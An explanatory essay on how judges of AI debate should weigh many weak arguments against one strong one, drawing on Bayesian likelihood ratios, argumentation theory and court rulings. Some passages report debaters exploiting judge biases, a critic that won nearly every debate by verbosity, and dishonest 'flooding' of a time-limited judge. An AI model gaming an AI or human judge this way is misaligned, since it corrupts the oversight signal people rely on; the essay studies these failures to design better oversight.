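# How judges should weigh many weak arguments against one strong one in AI debate

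## What a judge of an AI debate has to decide

AI debate is a method for training and checking AI systems in which two of them argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner. The judge, a person or a weaker AI model, knows less about the question than the debaters and has little time. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI, in *AI safety via debate*, to address a problem with supervision. Developers often train a system by asking people to rate its behaviour, which works as long as people can recognise good behaviour. Someone who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still tell whether it did one, but a person rating a long proof or a research finding may miss the flaw that makes it wrong. A second AI system rewarded for finding flaws could point it out.

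Both debaters see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped reading after the third statement would have chosen Alaska without learning about the expedited service. The debaters follow one line of objection and reply rather than listing every argument for each place. If both play well, where that line ends is evidence about the lines they did not pursue. Similarly, a Go novice can learn from the final score of a game between two strong players without understanding their moves.

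The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call a central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. They treat this as an empirical claim, though a theoretical analogy supports it. If the judge is a fast algorithm and the debaters play perfectly, debate can settle any question in the class PSPACE, roughly the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who can only check a single proposed answer reaches the class NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify. Human judges, however, are not fast algorithms. According to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, language models in 2018 were also too weak to run the natural-language version, so the three researchers relied on conceptual arguments and a toy experiment with images.

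### Who judges, and what the verdict is for

Irving and colleagues had a human judge in mind, but they expected human time to run short and suggested training a model to predict people's verdicts. Many researchers now use a language model as the judge from the start. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is one example. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. In a blog post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton give a practical reason for using an AI judge, which is that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and people cannot rate such attempts fast enough. They say people should instead design the rules of the debate and audit the results.

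It matters whether the judge is a human or a weaker AI model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares the two on debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. The human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% of the time after it, while the weaker AI judges showed no such correction. On questions of this type, the judges that developers can afford to use at scale may therefore benefit least from hearing both sides.

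The judge's verdict is often also used as a training reward. Kenton and colleagues had one model solve a mathematics problem and then, as critic, argue that the solution was wrong. They asked a weaker judge for its verdict eight times and rewarded each role with its share of the votes, so if six of the eight favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training then made the model more likely to repeat whatever had been rewarded, but did not change the judge.

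Under this arrangement, a judge's consistent bias does more harm than random errors, which spoil only a few debates. If the judge regularly favours the longer list of arguments, for example, the debaters will learn to write longer lists. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. Their team saw this happen in preliminary runs, where a critic without a word limit became long-winded and won almost every debate.

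People can be swayed by similar tactics. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI debate about a detective story. In most of these debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, such as a liking for jargon or length. Verdicts moved by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side. That side accused the real culprit in half of the rewritten debates and an innocent suspect in the other half, so the shift did not track who was right. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure is better evidence of what a determined debater can achieve than of what happens in the average debate.

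### Twelve arguments against one

In a hypothetical case, an AI research agent reports that an additive extends the life of battery cells. Debater A defends the report with twelve arguments, each weak on its own. Debater B makes one argument against it, that an outside laboratory repeated the test and found no gain. Before the debate, the judge thinks the report is equally likely to be true or false.

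To compare such arguments, the judge needs a measure of strength. The usual one is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For evidence against the claim, the judge inverts the ratio, so a larger number always means a stronger argument. Suppose one of A's arguments is that a chemically similar additive did well in another type of cell, and the chance of finding such a precedent is 60% if the report is true and 40% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5.

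Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, turns this ratio into a change of opinion. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, build it into their mathematical model of a debate's judge. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

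The judge's prior odds are 1 to 1. A judge who heard only about the precedent should hold odds of 1 × 1.5, or 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60%. A careful repeat test by the outside laboratory might find no gain 80% of the time if the additive does nothing, and 4% of the time if it works. The ratio is 20, so a judge who heard only this argument should hold odds of 20 to 1 against the report, which gives it a probability of about 5%.

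Suppose each of A's twelve arguments has a ratio of 1.5, and B's one argument has a ratio of 20. A weak argument is one that should move a careful judge's odds a little, and a strong argument is one that should move them a lot, with no sharp line between the two. A weak argument can still be true and well made. The precedent, for example, can be genuine and still be only slight evidence about this additive. The ratios describe how much the arguments should move the judge, which may differ from how persuasive they sound. The judge reads the thirteen arguments without being given their ratios.

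A hurried judge can go wrong with these thirteen arguments in two opposite ways. One is to count them and decide that A wins because twelve is more than one. By that method, A would also win with twelve arguments that each had a ratio of 1.01, which even together should hardly move anyone. In research that the Rotman School of Management summarises, readers with little at stake found nine arguments more persuasive than three, whether the arguments were strong or not. Courts warn jurors against the same habit. The Ninth Circuit's *Credibility of Witnesses* (2024), a model instruction for US federal juries, states that the weight of evidence does not necessarily depend on how many witnesses testify.

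The opposite mistake is to dismiss every argument that is not decisive. A judge who does this rejects each of A's twelve arguments because none of them alone proves that the additive works. Only B's argument is left, so B wins. But an argument that doesn't settle a question still shifts the odds. Two independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of 2.25 and move the judge from 50% to 69%. A judge who tests each argument separately for proof misses this combined effect, however many arguments A has.

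Trained judges make this mistake too. In *Al-Adahi v. Obama*, a case about a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, the government had several pieces of evidence that the man belonged to al-Qaida. The opinion of the D.C. Circuit (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, records that the trial judge applied the "preponderance" standard, under which a claim need only be more likely true than not. Extracts in Georgetown Law's *Al Adahi v. Obama* (2010) show that the judge considered each piece separately, finding that the man's ties to bin Laden could not prove membership and that neither his stay in an al-Qaida guesthouse nor his attendance at a training camp was sufficient in itself. The appeals court called this approach "a fundamental mistake" because it required each piece to prove the case without regard to the others. CALCRIM's *Evaluating Conflicting Evidence* (2017), a standard instruction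 for California juries, comes close to naming both errors when it tells jurors not to simply count witnesses and not to disregard any witness without a reason.

The original rules of AI debate make it tempting to dismiss a case built from many weak arguments. In competitive debates between people, speakers are penalized for leaving an opposing argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues instead wanted a debater to be able to win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent gave. Without that rule, a short debate could not stand in for a large tree of possible arguments. They saw that the rule becomes tricky when someone combines several sources of weak evidence into a strong case, as A is trying to do. They suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater who made it had overstated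 it. They added that experiments would have to show whether such debates work, since people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

### A judge with ten minutes

With a free week, the judge in the battery case could look into all thirteen arguments, but the method is meant for judges who have far less time. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI (2019), describes debates between people who stood in for AI systems. One debater defended the right answer to a tricky physics question and the other defended a clearly worse one. A typical question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. In each round, a debater had 250 characters, about forty words, to state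 a claim and two to four supporting claims.

On that budget, the battery judge has about 46 seconds for each of the thirteen arguments, including the time to reach a verdict. If A put all twelve of its arguments into one turn, each would get about twenty characters.

Barnes and colleagues set the 90% target deliberately high because they wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, which a judge who does slightly better than chance would not demonstrate. Their earlier, free-form debates had fallen well short of that, only partly for lack of time. Even clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour did not reliably find the right answer. The dishonest debater ignored requests to concentrate on one point, or pretended not to understand them, and the judge lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Both sides ended up repeating their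 most attractive material. The team responded with rules that narrow a debate to one disputed claim.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how much work human oversight takes by counting the places in a debate's transcript that the judge must look at, and finds that, in theory, this number can stay small even for complex tasks. The result applies to well-designed debates, but a judge who already has thirteen arguments still has to decide which of them to read closely.

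A debater who knows the judge's limits can exploit them. Flooding means trying to win by number, offering more arguments than the opponent can answer or the judge can check. The closest thing to it in the theory of debate is what Kovařík and Carey call distracting evidence. Their model judge updates correctly on each piece of evidence but considers only a fixed number of pieces. They construct questions in which a dishonest debater can reveal an apparent problem with the true answer. The judge's confidence in that answer then falls to zero until the honest debater explains the problem. In the harsher version, explaining one problem takes the honest debater several turns. The dishonest debater only has to keep raising problems until the judge reaches the limit and goes with a first impression that may be wrong.

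Suppose each of A's twelve arguments takes a sentence to make and a paragraph to answer, and B has room for three paragraphs. Nine arguments will go unanswered, whatever their merits. The same twelve arguments would not amount to flooding if B had more room and the judge had more time, so the judge cannot recognise flooding from the length of the list alone. An honest debater may also have a long list, because a true claim about battery chemistry can be supported by many small pieces of evidence and no conclusive one. The judge therefore has to decide when many weak arguments should outweigh one strong argument, and how to tell when there is little time.

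## Sorting the arguments by how they support the conclusion

The judge should first work out how each side's arguments combine to support its conclusion. Suppose a debater gives five independent arguments, each with a 50% chance of being sound. The chance that they establish the conclusion is about 3% if it needs all five to be sound, and about 97% if it needs only one.

In a chain, every argument has to hold for the conclusion to follow. Suppose A had defended the battery report by arguing that the additive coats the electrode, that the coating keeps the electrolyte (the liquid that carries charge inside the cell) from breaking down, and that a cell with intact electrolyte keeps its capacity for longer. If the coating never forms, the other two steps give the judge no reason to expect a longer life.

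Separate routes are arguments that would each establish the conclusion alone. For example, A might have cited long-term tests by three teams, each thorough enough to settle the question if the team made no mistake. Accumulating arguments, such as A's twelve in the battery case, are each too weak to establish the conclusion but may be strong enough together.

A judge can tell these structures apart by asking what happens to the conclusion if one argument fails. If the argument is a link in a chain, the conclusion loses all the support that the chain gave it. If it is a separate route, the conclusion stands as long as another route is sound. If it is one of several accumulating arguments, the case gets a little weaker. An argument that fails gives the conclusion no support, but its failure doesn't show that the conclusion is false. A judge who finds that A's mechanism fails should return to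 the even odds they started with, not conclude that the additive is useless.

The judge has to answer this question from the content of the arguments, because debaters have reasons to misrepresent how the arguments depend on each other. A can number the three steps of the mechanism so that they look like three independent reasons. B can claim that A's whole case rests on the argument about the similar additive, when eleven other arguments would still hold without it.

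### The arithmetic of each structure

Take a chain of five links, each 90% likely to hold. If the links are independent, the chance that all five hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

The whole chain is only somewhat more likely than not to hold, even though each link looks safe. Multiplying the probabilities still works if the links depend on one another, provided that each 90% is the chance that a link holds given that the earlier ones do.

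For separate routes, the judge works out the chance that they all fail. Suppose there are five independent routes, each only 30% likely to be sound. Each has a 70% chance of failing, so the chance that at least one is sound is

1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 1 − 0.17 = 0.83

A judge who checks separately whether each argument is probably sound gets this comparison backwards. The judge would accept all five links and reject all five routes, even though the routes make the better case. Testing arguments one at a time is too lenient on chains and too harsh on arguments that support the conclusion in any other way.

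The structure also determines how much one good objection weakens the case. The table shows five arguments of each type before and after an objection completely defeats one of them.

| Five independent arguments | Before the objection | After one argument fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, each link 90% likely to hold | 59% | 0% |
| Separate routes, each 30% likely to be sound | 83% | 76% |
| Accumulating arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 | 88% | 84% |

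The figures for the chain and the separate routes are the chance that the arguments establish the conclusion. The figures for the accumulating arguments are the probability of the conclusion itself, calculated by starting from even odds and multiplying by the ratios. A partial objection also weakens the chain more than the separate routes. If B halves the chance that one link holds, the chance that the whole chain holds falls from 59% to 30%. If B halves the chance that one route is sound, the chance that at least one route is sound falls only from 83% to 80%.

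Irving and colleagues' rule that exposing one flaw can win a debate therefore suits chains, but not A's twelve arguments.

Structures can also be nested, and a single strong argument often contains a chain. The outside laboratory's failure to find a gain counts heavily against the report only if the laboratory used the same additive at the same dose in comparable cells, ran enough charging cycles, and measured capacity correctly. The ratio of 20 (80% divided by 4%) depends on the laboratory having done all of this.

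Suppose instead that the judge is only 90% sure of each of the five conditions, and that a botched test would find no gain 80% of the time whether or not the additive works. The test then has a 59% chance of being sound and a 41% chance of being botched. If the additive works, the chance of finding no gain is 0.59 × 4% plus 0.41 × 80%, or about 35%. If it does nothing, the chance is still 80%. The likelihood ratio drops from 20 to about 2.3. Even with 99% confidence in each condition, it would be only about 10. Doubts that each seem minor can remove most of a strong argument's strength, so A may gain more by questioning one condition of the repeat test than by adding a thirteenth argument.

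### Rebutting and undercutting

An opponent can rebut a case by giving evidence against its conclusion, or undercut an argument by showing that it fails to support the conclusion. B's repeat test rebuts the report, since it is evidence that the additive does not work, but it does not show what is wrong with any of A's twelve arguments. If B had shown that the agent charged the cells containing the additive more gently than those without it, B would have undercut every argument that relied on comparing the two groups.

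The judge has to treat these attacks differently. A rebuttal leaves A's arguments in place and adds an argument against their conclusion, while undercutting removes A's arguments without adding any for B. If B undercut all twelve of A's arguments and offered nothing else, the judge would return to a probability of 50%. If the judge had only the repeat test to go on, they would give the report a probability of about 5%. A debater who says that the additive does not work because the evidence for it is flawed is presenting an undercutting objection as a rebuttal.

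Undercutting is most effective against a premise that several arguments share. Suppose eight of A's twelve arguments come from the agent's own comparison of the two groups. The treated cells held more charge after 100 and 300 cycles, swelled less, ran cooler, and so on. If B shows that the gentler charging would have produced all these differences anyway, that one objection removes eight arguments and leaves four, so A can't fairly complain that B answered only one of the twelve.

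Separate routes also support a conclusion less than they appear to when they share a premise. Suppose each of the five routes needs the same premise, which is 50% likely to be true, and a further step of its own, which is 60% likely to hold. Each route then has a 30% chance of being sound. The chance that at least one is sound would be 83% if the routes were independent, but it is 49% because all five fail if the premise is false. The judge should therefore ask what would happen if a premise failed, as well as what would happen if an argument did.

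### The chain and the rope in court

Courts faced this sorting problem long before AI researchers did. Many criminal cases depend on circumstantial evidence, meaning facts from which a jury can infer guilt although nobody testifies to having seen the crime. In *Regina v Exall And Others* (1866), the English judge Chief Baron Pollock compared such evidence to a rope of several cords rather than a chain, which would fall if any one link broke. One strand might be too weak to hold the weight, but "three stranded together may be quite of sufficient strength". In the same way, circumstances that each raise no more than a suspicion can together support a firm conclusion of guilt.

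Two years later the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce recommended the same model for philosophy. He thought reasoning should resemble a cable, whose fibres can be very slender as long as they are numerous and closely connected, rather than a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link.

Some circumstantial cases, however, depend on a single fact. If the prosecution can prove murder only by showing that the accused was in the city, a solid alibi for that day ends the case, however many other facts look suspicious. Australian courts take their test for such facts from the High Court's decision in *Shepherd v The Queen* (1990). Under this test, as summarised in LEAP Legal Software's note on a 2016 New South Wales ruling, a fact is an indispensable link if its absence would compel an acquittal. This applies the earlier question about failure to a criminal trial, where an acquittal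 shows that the conclusion has lost its support.

The jury must be sure of an indispensable link beyond reasonable doubt before inferring guilt from it, but a strand does not have to meet that standard by itself. Arithmetic supports this difference, since a chain of five independent links is 90% reliable only if each link is about 98% reliable, while several strands can reach 90% together even if none comes close alone.

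Applying the stricter standard to the wrong kind of case can mislead a jury. In the 2016 ruling, Justice Bellew told the jury to treat the evidence as strands in a cable. He decided against telling them to think of links in a chain because the prosecution relied on many separate facts of varying weight, and that direction risked confusing the jurors.

Lawyers can also disagree about which facts are links. In a 2024 appeal that LEAP Legal Software describes, the defence argued that the prosecution could not prove that the appellant had joined an agreement to kill or seriously harm the victim. One issue on appeal was whether obtaining and using weapons was an indispensable step in the prosecution's reasoning. Such questions depend on the rest of the evidence. The weapons would be a link if they were the only sign of an agreement, but a strand if several other facts also pointed to one. A judge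 of an AI debate likewise needs to consider the other arguments before classifying any one of them.

### Dismissing facts one at a time

American courts have repeatedly corrected judges who assessed pieces of evidence separately when they should have weighed them together. *United States v. Arvizu* (2002) concerned a Border Patrol agent who stopped a vehicle near the Mexican border. In its *Brief for the United States*, the U.S. Department of Justice objected that the appeals court had given no weight to seven facts that the agent had observed. The Supreme Court ruled that judges must look at all the circumstances together, and called evaluating and rejecting them in isolation a "divide-and-conquer analysis".

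The U.S. Supreme Court's *District of Columbia v. Wesby* (2018) is closer to the battery case, because it involved many small facts against one that seemed decisive. Police in Washington found a late-night party in a house that neighbours had described as vacant. It had hardly any furniture, and guests had turned the living room into a makeshift strip club. Many scattered when they saw the officers, and two hid. Some said they were at a bachelor party, but nobody could identify the bachelor. But a woman known as Peaches said by telephone that she had given the guests permission to be there. The police arrested the guests for unlawful entry, and sixteen of them sued.

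The appeals court ruled for the guests. It treated the invitation as central, since people who believe their host may invite them do not intend to enter against the owner's wishes. It also found that the guests' flight was not enough "standing alone", and that the bare rooms were consistent with a new tenant. The Supreme Court reversed, finding that the appeals court had wrongly viewed each fact in isolation and dismissed facts because they could have an innocent explanation.

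An innocent explanation for a fact weakens it as evidence, but seldom makes it worthless. In the battery case, the good result for a similar additive still slightly supports the report, although that result could easily exist even if the report were false.

The Supreme Court also did not assume that the invitation was genuine. Peaches had first claimed to be renting the house and then admitted that she had no permission to use it, and hardly anyone at the party knew her name. Some of the small facts that weighed against the invitation therefore also gave the officers reason to doubt that it was genuine. The judge in an AI debate should look for this effect too, since a weak argument may matter most as an objection to the strong argument on the other side.

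The legal standard limits what *Wesby* can show. Police need only a substantial chance of criminal activity to make an arrest, a standard the Court called "not a high bar". Many weak facts together can meet it well before they make guilt more likely than not.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning in *District of Columbia v. R. W.* (April 2026). At about 2 a.m., a police officer answering a radio call about a suspicious vehicle saw two people run from a car as he arrived. The driver then began to reverse with a rear door still open. The local appeals court excluded the radio call and the passengers' flight from its analysis, and found that the late hour and the car's movement did not justify stopping the driver. The Supreme Court reversed. The passengers' flight might be weak evidence against a bystander, but it made the driver's hurried departure look like an attempt to hide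 something.

Justice Jackson, who dissented, pointed out that any readable opinion has to "tick through factors", giving some more weight than others and some none, before weighing them together. The majority had also gone through the facts in turn. Jackson thought the radio call deserved no weight because an officer cannot base a reasonable suspicion on a colleague's unsupported hunch, though she accepted that the flight might have deserved some. She is right that judges can and must examine each item, but they risk error if they give an item no weight before asking whether the other facts give it meaning.

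In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court assessed pieces of evidence both separately and together. A jury had convicted Curtis Kyles of murder, but the state had not disclosed several pieces of evidence that favoured him. The Court had to decide whether there was a reasonable probability that disclosing them would have changed the verdict. The lower appeals court appeared to have considered them one after another, calling one statement "not decisive" and the omission of another passage "insignificant". The Supreme Court required judges to consider the withheld evidence "collectively, not item by item". In a footnote, it explained that it first assessed the force of each item separately, since "there is no other way", and then assessed their combined effect.

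*Kyles* also shows the risk of relying on one source for much of a case. An informant known as Beanie led the police to the victim's car, told them that Kyles owned guns, and suggested that the victim's purse might be in Kyles's rubbish. The police found the purse there and the murder weapon behind Kyles's stove. The defence said that Beanie had planted the evidence, and by his own account he had visited Kyles's apartment twice on the day before the arrest. The withheld records showed that he had changed his story and was eager for the police to suspect Kyles. With these records, the defence could have questioned the car, the purse and the gun together by challenging Beanie, who connected all three to Kyles.

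The withheld evidence also weakened the eyewitness testimony, which was a separate part of the case. The prosecution's best witness had originally described a man of medium build, about 5 feet 4 or 5 inches tall. Kyles was thin and about six feet tall, while Beanie was 5 feet 5. The Court ordered a new trial, although it accepted that the withheld records would not have undercut every item of the state's evidence.

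### Screening each argument first

Courts that hear scientific evidence have a reason to be stricter, because an expert can assemble a long list of studies that have little to do with the case. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on exposure to PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. His experts relied on animal experiments and four studies of people. The trial judge examined the studies and excluded the experts' testimony.

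The Supreme Court found that she was entitled to do so. Infant mice had developed a different cancer after researchers injected them with massive doses of PCBs. Workers at an Italian factory and at a Monsanto plant had died of lung cancer more often than expected, but neither study attributed the deaths to PCBs. A Norwegian study concerned a type of mineral oil and did not mention PCBs. In Japan, people exposed to PCBs had also eaten toxic rice oil. The Court said that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion", and that this judge could reasonably find the studies insufficient "individually or in combination".

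The opinion treats these defects similarly, but they are different. The Norwegian study appears to have a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence about PCBs, so a hundred more like it would add nothing, and a judge can throw it out at the start. The Italian and Monsanto results are weak, but more deaths than expected could still be slight evidence of a link. Throwing out these two results because neither is sufficient alone repeats the mistake in *Wesby*.

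Justice Stevens raised this objection in a partial dissent. The experts had used a weight-of-the-evidence approach, drawing their conclusion from all the studies together without claiming that any one was enough, but the trial judge had assessed the studies one by one. Stevens added that the experts had relied on work by at least thirteen researchers, while the judge's opinion discussed only six of the studies. He agreed that each of the six was unpersuasive on its own, but thought an expert could reasonably infer a link from the Italian and Monsanto results combined with others. The majority decided only that the trial judge had acted within her discretion. It did not rule out such an inference, so *Joiner* does not require other judges to exclude similar evidence.

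In *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products* (2011), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, sided with the weight-of-the-evidence approach. A trial judge had excluded an expert who argued that chemical exposure could cause a particular cancer. According to passages that the Center for Progressive Reform quotes, the appeals court rejected the judge's "atomistic" assessment of the evidence. It found that the judge was wrong to conclude that the evidence as a whole could not support a reliable inference just because no single line of evidence could.

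Critics replied that the ruling could let in almost any expert testimony. Lasker, in *Manning the Daubert gate*, a guide for defence lawyers, described the expert's opinion as resting solely on a "self-proclaimed" weighing of the evidence. The National Law Review's *Rejecting Milward* (2012) went further and argued that such weighing is no method at all, because it leaves too much to the expert's discretion. The criticism is strong when an expert gives an overall conclusion without saying what each study contributed, because nobody can then tell whether the conclusion depends on one good study, ten irrelevant ones, or the expert's prior opinion. A debater who tells the judge that the evidence is overwhelming when taken together should likewise have to explain what each piece contributes, though each contribution may be small.

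The later history of *Milward* shows that a case can combine an accumulation with a chain. The plaintiffs had to prove both that the chemical could cause the disease and that it had caused this man's disease. The 2011 ruling revived their case on the first point, and the First Circuit later recounted how the case then moved to the second. The plaintiffs needed expert testimony to prove the second point, and Midpage's *Milward v. Rust-Oleum Corp* records that they had no admissible expert left. No amount of evidence on the first point could make up for the lack of proof on the second.

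The current wording of Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony in US federal courts, took effect on December 1, 2023. A committee spent six years on the change, and its official reporter describes it in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Capra, 2024). The side that offers an expert must now show the judge that four things are "more likely than not" true: (1) the expert's knowledge will help the jury or judge, (2) the testimony is based on "sufficient facts or data", (3) it comes from reliable principles and methods, and (4) the opinion "reflects a reliable application of the principles and methods". The first three follow the text published by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, and the fourth is quoted from Carlton Fields' *Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 Take Effect in December 2023*.

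As DLA Piper (2023) explain, the change clarifies which questions the judge must settle before the jury weighs the testimony. Many courts had been leaving the jury to decide whether an expert had enough evidence. A judge can no longer cite the jury's role to avoid that question.

The new wording of Rule 702 makes screening stricter, but it does not tell judges to require that each study prove the expert's opinion on its own. The judge asks whether the facts and data are sufficient for the opinion, and many modest studies together might be. The rule's four requirements form a chain, because testimony that fails any one of them is inadmissible, but evidence can still accumulate within a single requirement.

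Screening goes wrong when the judge asks whether an argument proves the conclusion instead of whether it supports it at all. A judge who weighs everything together can err by letting irrelevant items make the case seem stronger, or by overlooking a missing link because there is a lot of evidence on another point.

The battery judge can screen the arguments quickly. Suppose A pointed out that the additive is already on sale as an industrial lubricant. That would be just as likely if the agent's report were false, so the judge could discard the point without knowing any chemistry. The judge would keep A's twelve original arguments, since each slightly favours the report, and would keep B's repeat test as long as there is good reason to think the laboratory ran it properly.

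## Choosing a rule for combining strong and weak arguments

After screening, the battery judge still has twelve weak arguments for the report and one strong argument against it, and needs a rule for combining them. Formal argumentation theory, a branch of AI that models disputes as networks of arguments attacking one another, has three such rules. Under a quality-first rule, the side with the strongest single argument wins, no matter how many weaker arguments the other side has. Under a number-first rule, the side with more arguments wins, even if they are weak. Under a compensation rule, enough weak arguments can make up for one strong one.

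In *Acceptability Semantics for Weighted Argumentation Frameworks*, Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues (2017) precisely defined quality first, number first and compensation, and proved that no rule can satisfy more than one of them. Each argument starts with a strength between 0 and 1, which attacks from other arguments reduce. If two claims start out equally strong, quality first requires the one with the strongest attacker to end up weaker, while number first requires the one with more attackers to end up weaker, not counting attackers whose strength is zero. Compensation requires only that in some case several weak attackers do exactly as much damage as fewer attackers that include a stronger one.

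In their example, every argument starts at full strength. One claim has two attackers, each weakened because it is itself attacked, and a rival claim has one unchallenged attacker. Their quality-first formula scores the first claim higher than the rival (0.66 against 0.5), the number-first formula scores it lower (0.3 against 0.33), and the compensating formula scores both at 0.5. *Abstract Weighted Based Gradual Semantics in Argumentation Theory* (2024) reports that the literature concentrates on these formulas, and *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation* (2025) uses them again.

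### Three verdicts on the battery report

The formulas deal with attacks, so the battery case needs translating. B's repeat test attacks the claim that the additive works, and A's twelve arguments attack the claim that it does nothing. The likelihood ratios also have to fit a scale from 0 to 1. One simple conversion is (ratio − 1) ÷ (ratio + 1), which gives 0 to an irrelevant argument and nearly 1 to an overwhelming one. Each of A's arguments then has a strength of 0.2, and the repeat test has a strength of about 0.9. If both claims start at 1, their scores after the attacks are:

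- quality first: 1 ÷ (1 + strength of the strongest attacker)
- number first: 1 ÷ (1 + number of attackers + their average strength)
- compensation: 1 ÷ (1 + total strength of the attackers)

| Rule | "The additive works" | "The additive does nothing" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality first | 0.53 | 0.83 | B |
| Number first | 0.34 | 0.08 | A |
| Compensation | 0.53 | 0.29 | A |

A wins under two of the rules. It needs only two weak arguments under number first, but five under the compensating formula.

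Amgoud and colleagues think each rule suits some debates. They suggest quality first for debates that need expertise. For example, if a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, disagrees with three students, people will probably believe the medallist. But compensation can give the same answer. If the medallist's word has a ratio of 20 and each student's has a ratio of 2, the students' combined ratio is only 8. The rules give different answers when the weaker side is much larger or the gap in strength is small. Under quality first, one argument with a ratio of 1.6 would defeat any number of independent arguments with a ratio of 1.5, which is hard to defend.

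Their example for putting number first is a debate about the best YouTuber, in which each argument is that some viewer follows one candidate and not the other. Counting arguments works there because the number of followers is a large part of what the debate is about. It doesn't work for deciding whether a battery report is true, because the report's truth doesn't depend on how many arguments there are for it.

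### Multiplying the likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule is also a form of compensation. If the thirteen arguments are independent, the judge multiplies A's ratios together and divides by B's:

1.5¹² ÷ 20 ≈ 130 ÷ 20 ≈ 6.5

A judge who starts from even odds should end with odds of about 6.5 to 1 that the additive works, a probability of 87%. A needs at least eight weak arguments to win, since seven have a combined likelihood ratio of only 17. Under the compensating formula in the table, A needed five, because that formula adds strengths on a scale somebody had to choose, whereas the Bayesian calculation uses the likelihood ratios directly.

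A judge who prefers adding to multiplying can use logarithms. Nair (2021), in *"Adding Up" Reasons*, measures how strongly evidence supports a claim by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. With logarithms to base 2, evidence that is twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false scores 1. Each of A's arguments scores about 0.58, for a total of 7.0, and B's argument scores 4.3. The difference of 2.7 corresponds to the same odds of 6.5 to 1.

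Nair states that the scores add up in this way only if two pieces of evidence are independent given that the claim is true, and also independent given that it is false. If the judge assumes that the additive works, learning that the treated cells ran cooler should not make it more likely that a similar additive did well elsewhere. The same should hold if the judge assumes that the additive does nothing. The arguments may still tend to turn up together, because a working additive makes all of them more likely.

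Under the two simpler rules, a debater can gain by repackaging the same evidence. Under number first, B could outnumber A by splitting the repeat test into thirteen points about the dose, the cells, the measurements and so on. Under quality first, A could defeat the repeat test by presenting its twelve observations as a single argument with a ratio of 130. Multiplying the ratios removes this advantage, because the product stays the same however a debater splits or merges the evidence, provided that the judge assigns each part its ratio in light of the parts already counted.

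However, small errors in the ratios can change the result. If the correct ratio for each of A's arguments is 1.25 instead of 1.5, the product is about 15 and B wins. The break-even point is about 1.28. The similar additive's ratio of 1.5 came from chances of 60% and 40%. At 56% and 44%, the ratio would be just under the break-even point, and few judges could tell these cases apart by reading a debate. Random misjudgements partly cancel over twelve arguments, but a habit of slightly overrating weak arguments inflates every ratio.

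B's ratio depends heavily on the chance that the laboratory would miss a real gain. At 4% the ratio is 20, but at 0.5% it would be 160 and B would win. The calculation also treats A's twelve arguments as a fair sample of the evidence. Correcting for shared sources and one-sided selection can greatly reduce A's figure of 130.

### Whether reasons add up

Philosophers and computer scientists use the term "accrual" for the combining of separate arguments for one conclusion, and some have denied that it happens. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, argued that reasons for belief do not accrue, although reasons for action seem to. In one example, Brown says that the president of Fredonia has been assassinated, and Smith then says the same. Pollock explained the apparent gain in support by saying that the listener now has a single new reason, that two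 people have said it, whose strength depends on how often such pairs of statements are true. Two statements are better evidence than one if people speak independently, but worse if people tend to back each other up only when they are making something up. The listener cannot tell which is the case from the strength of each statement alone.

When the arguments for a conclusion remain separate, Pollock gives the conclusion the strength of the strongest one. A's twelve arguments would then count for no more than the strongest of them alone, and B would win.

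Pollock disagrees with Bayes' rule less than this suggests. A Bayesian also needs to know how probable the whole set of evidence is, and multiplies individual ratios only as a shortcut when the arguments are independent. Pollock would let the judge rely on the full set if the judge knew how often reports with such support turn out to be true. They differ when the judge has no such record, as with a new battery additive. Pollock's judge then falls back on the best argument, while a Bayesian judge estimates how far the arguments overlap. That estimate may be poor, but ignoring the other eleven arguments amounts to assuming that they overlap completely with the best one.

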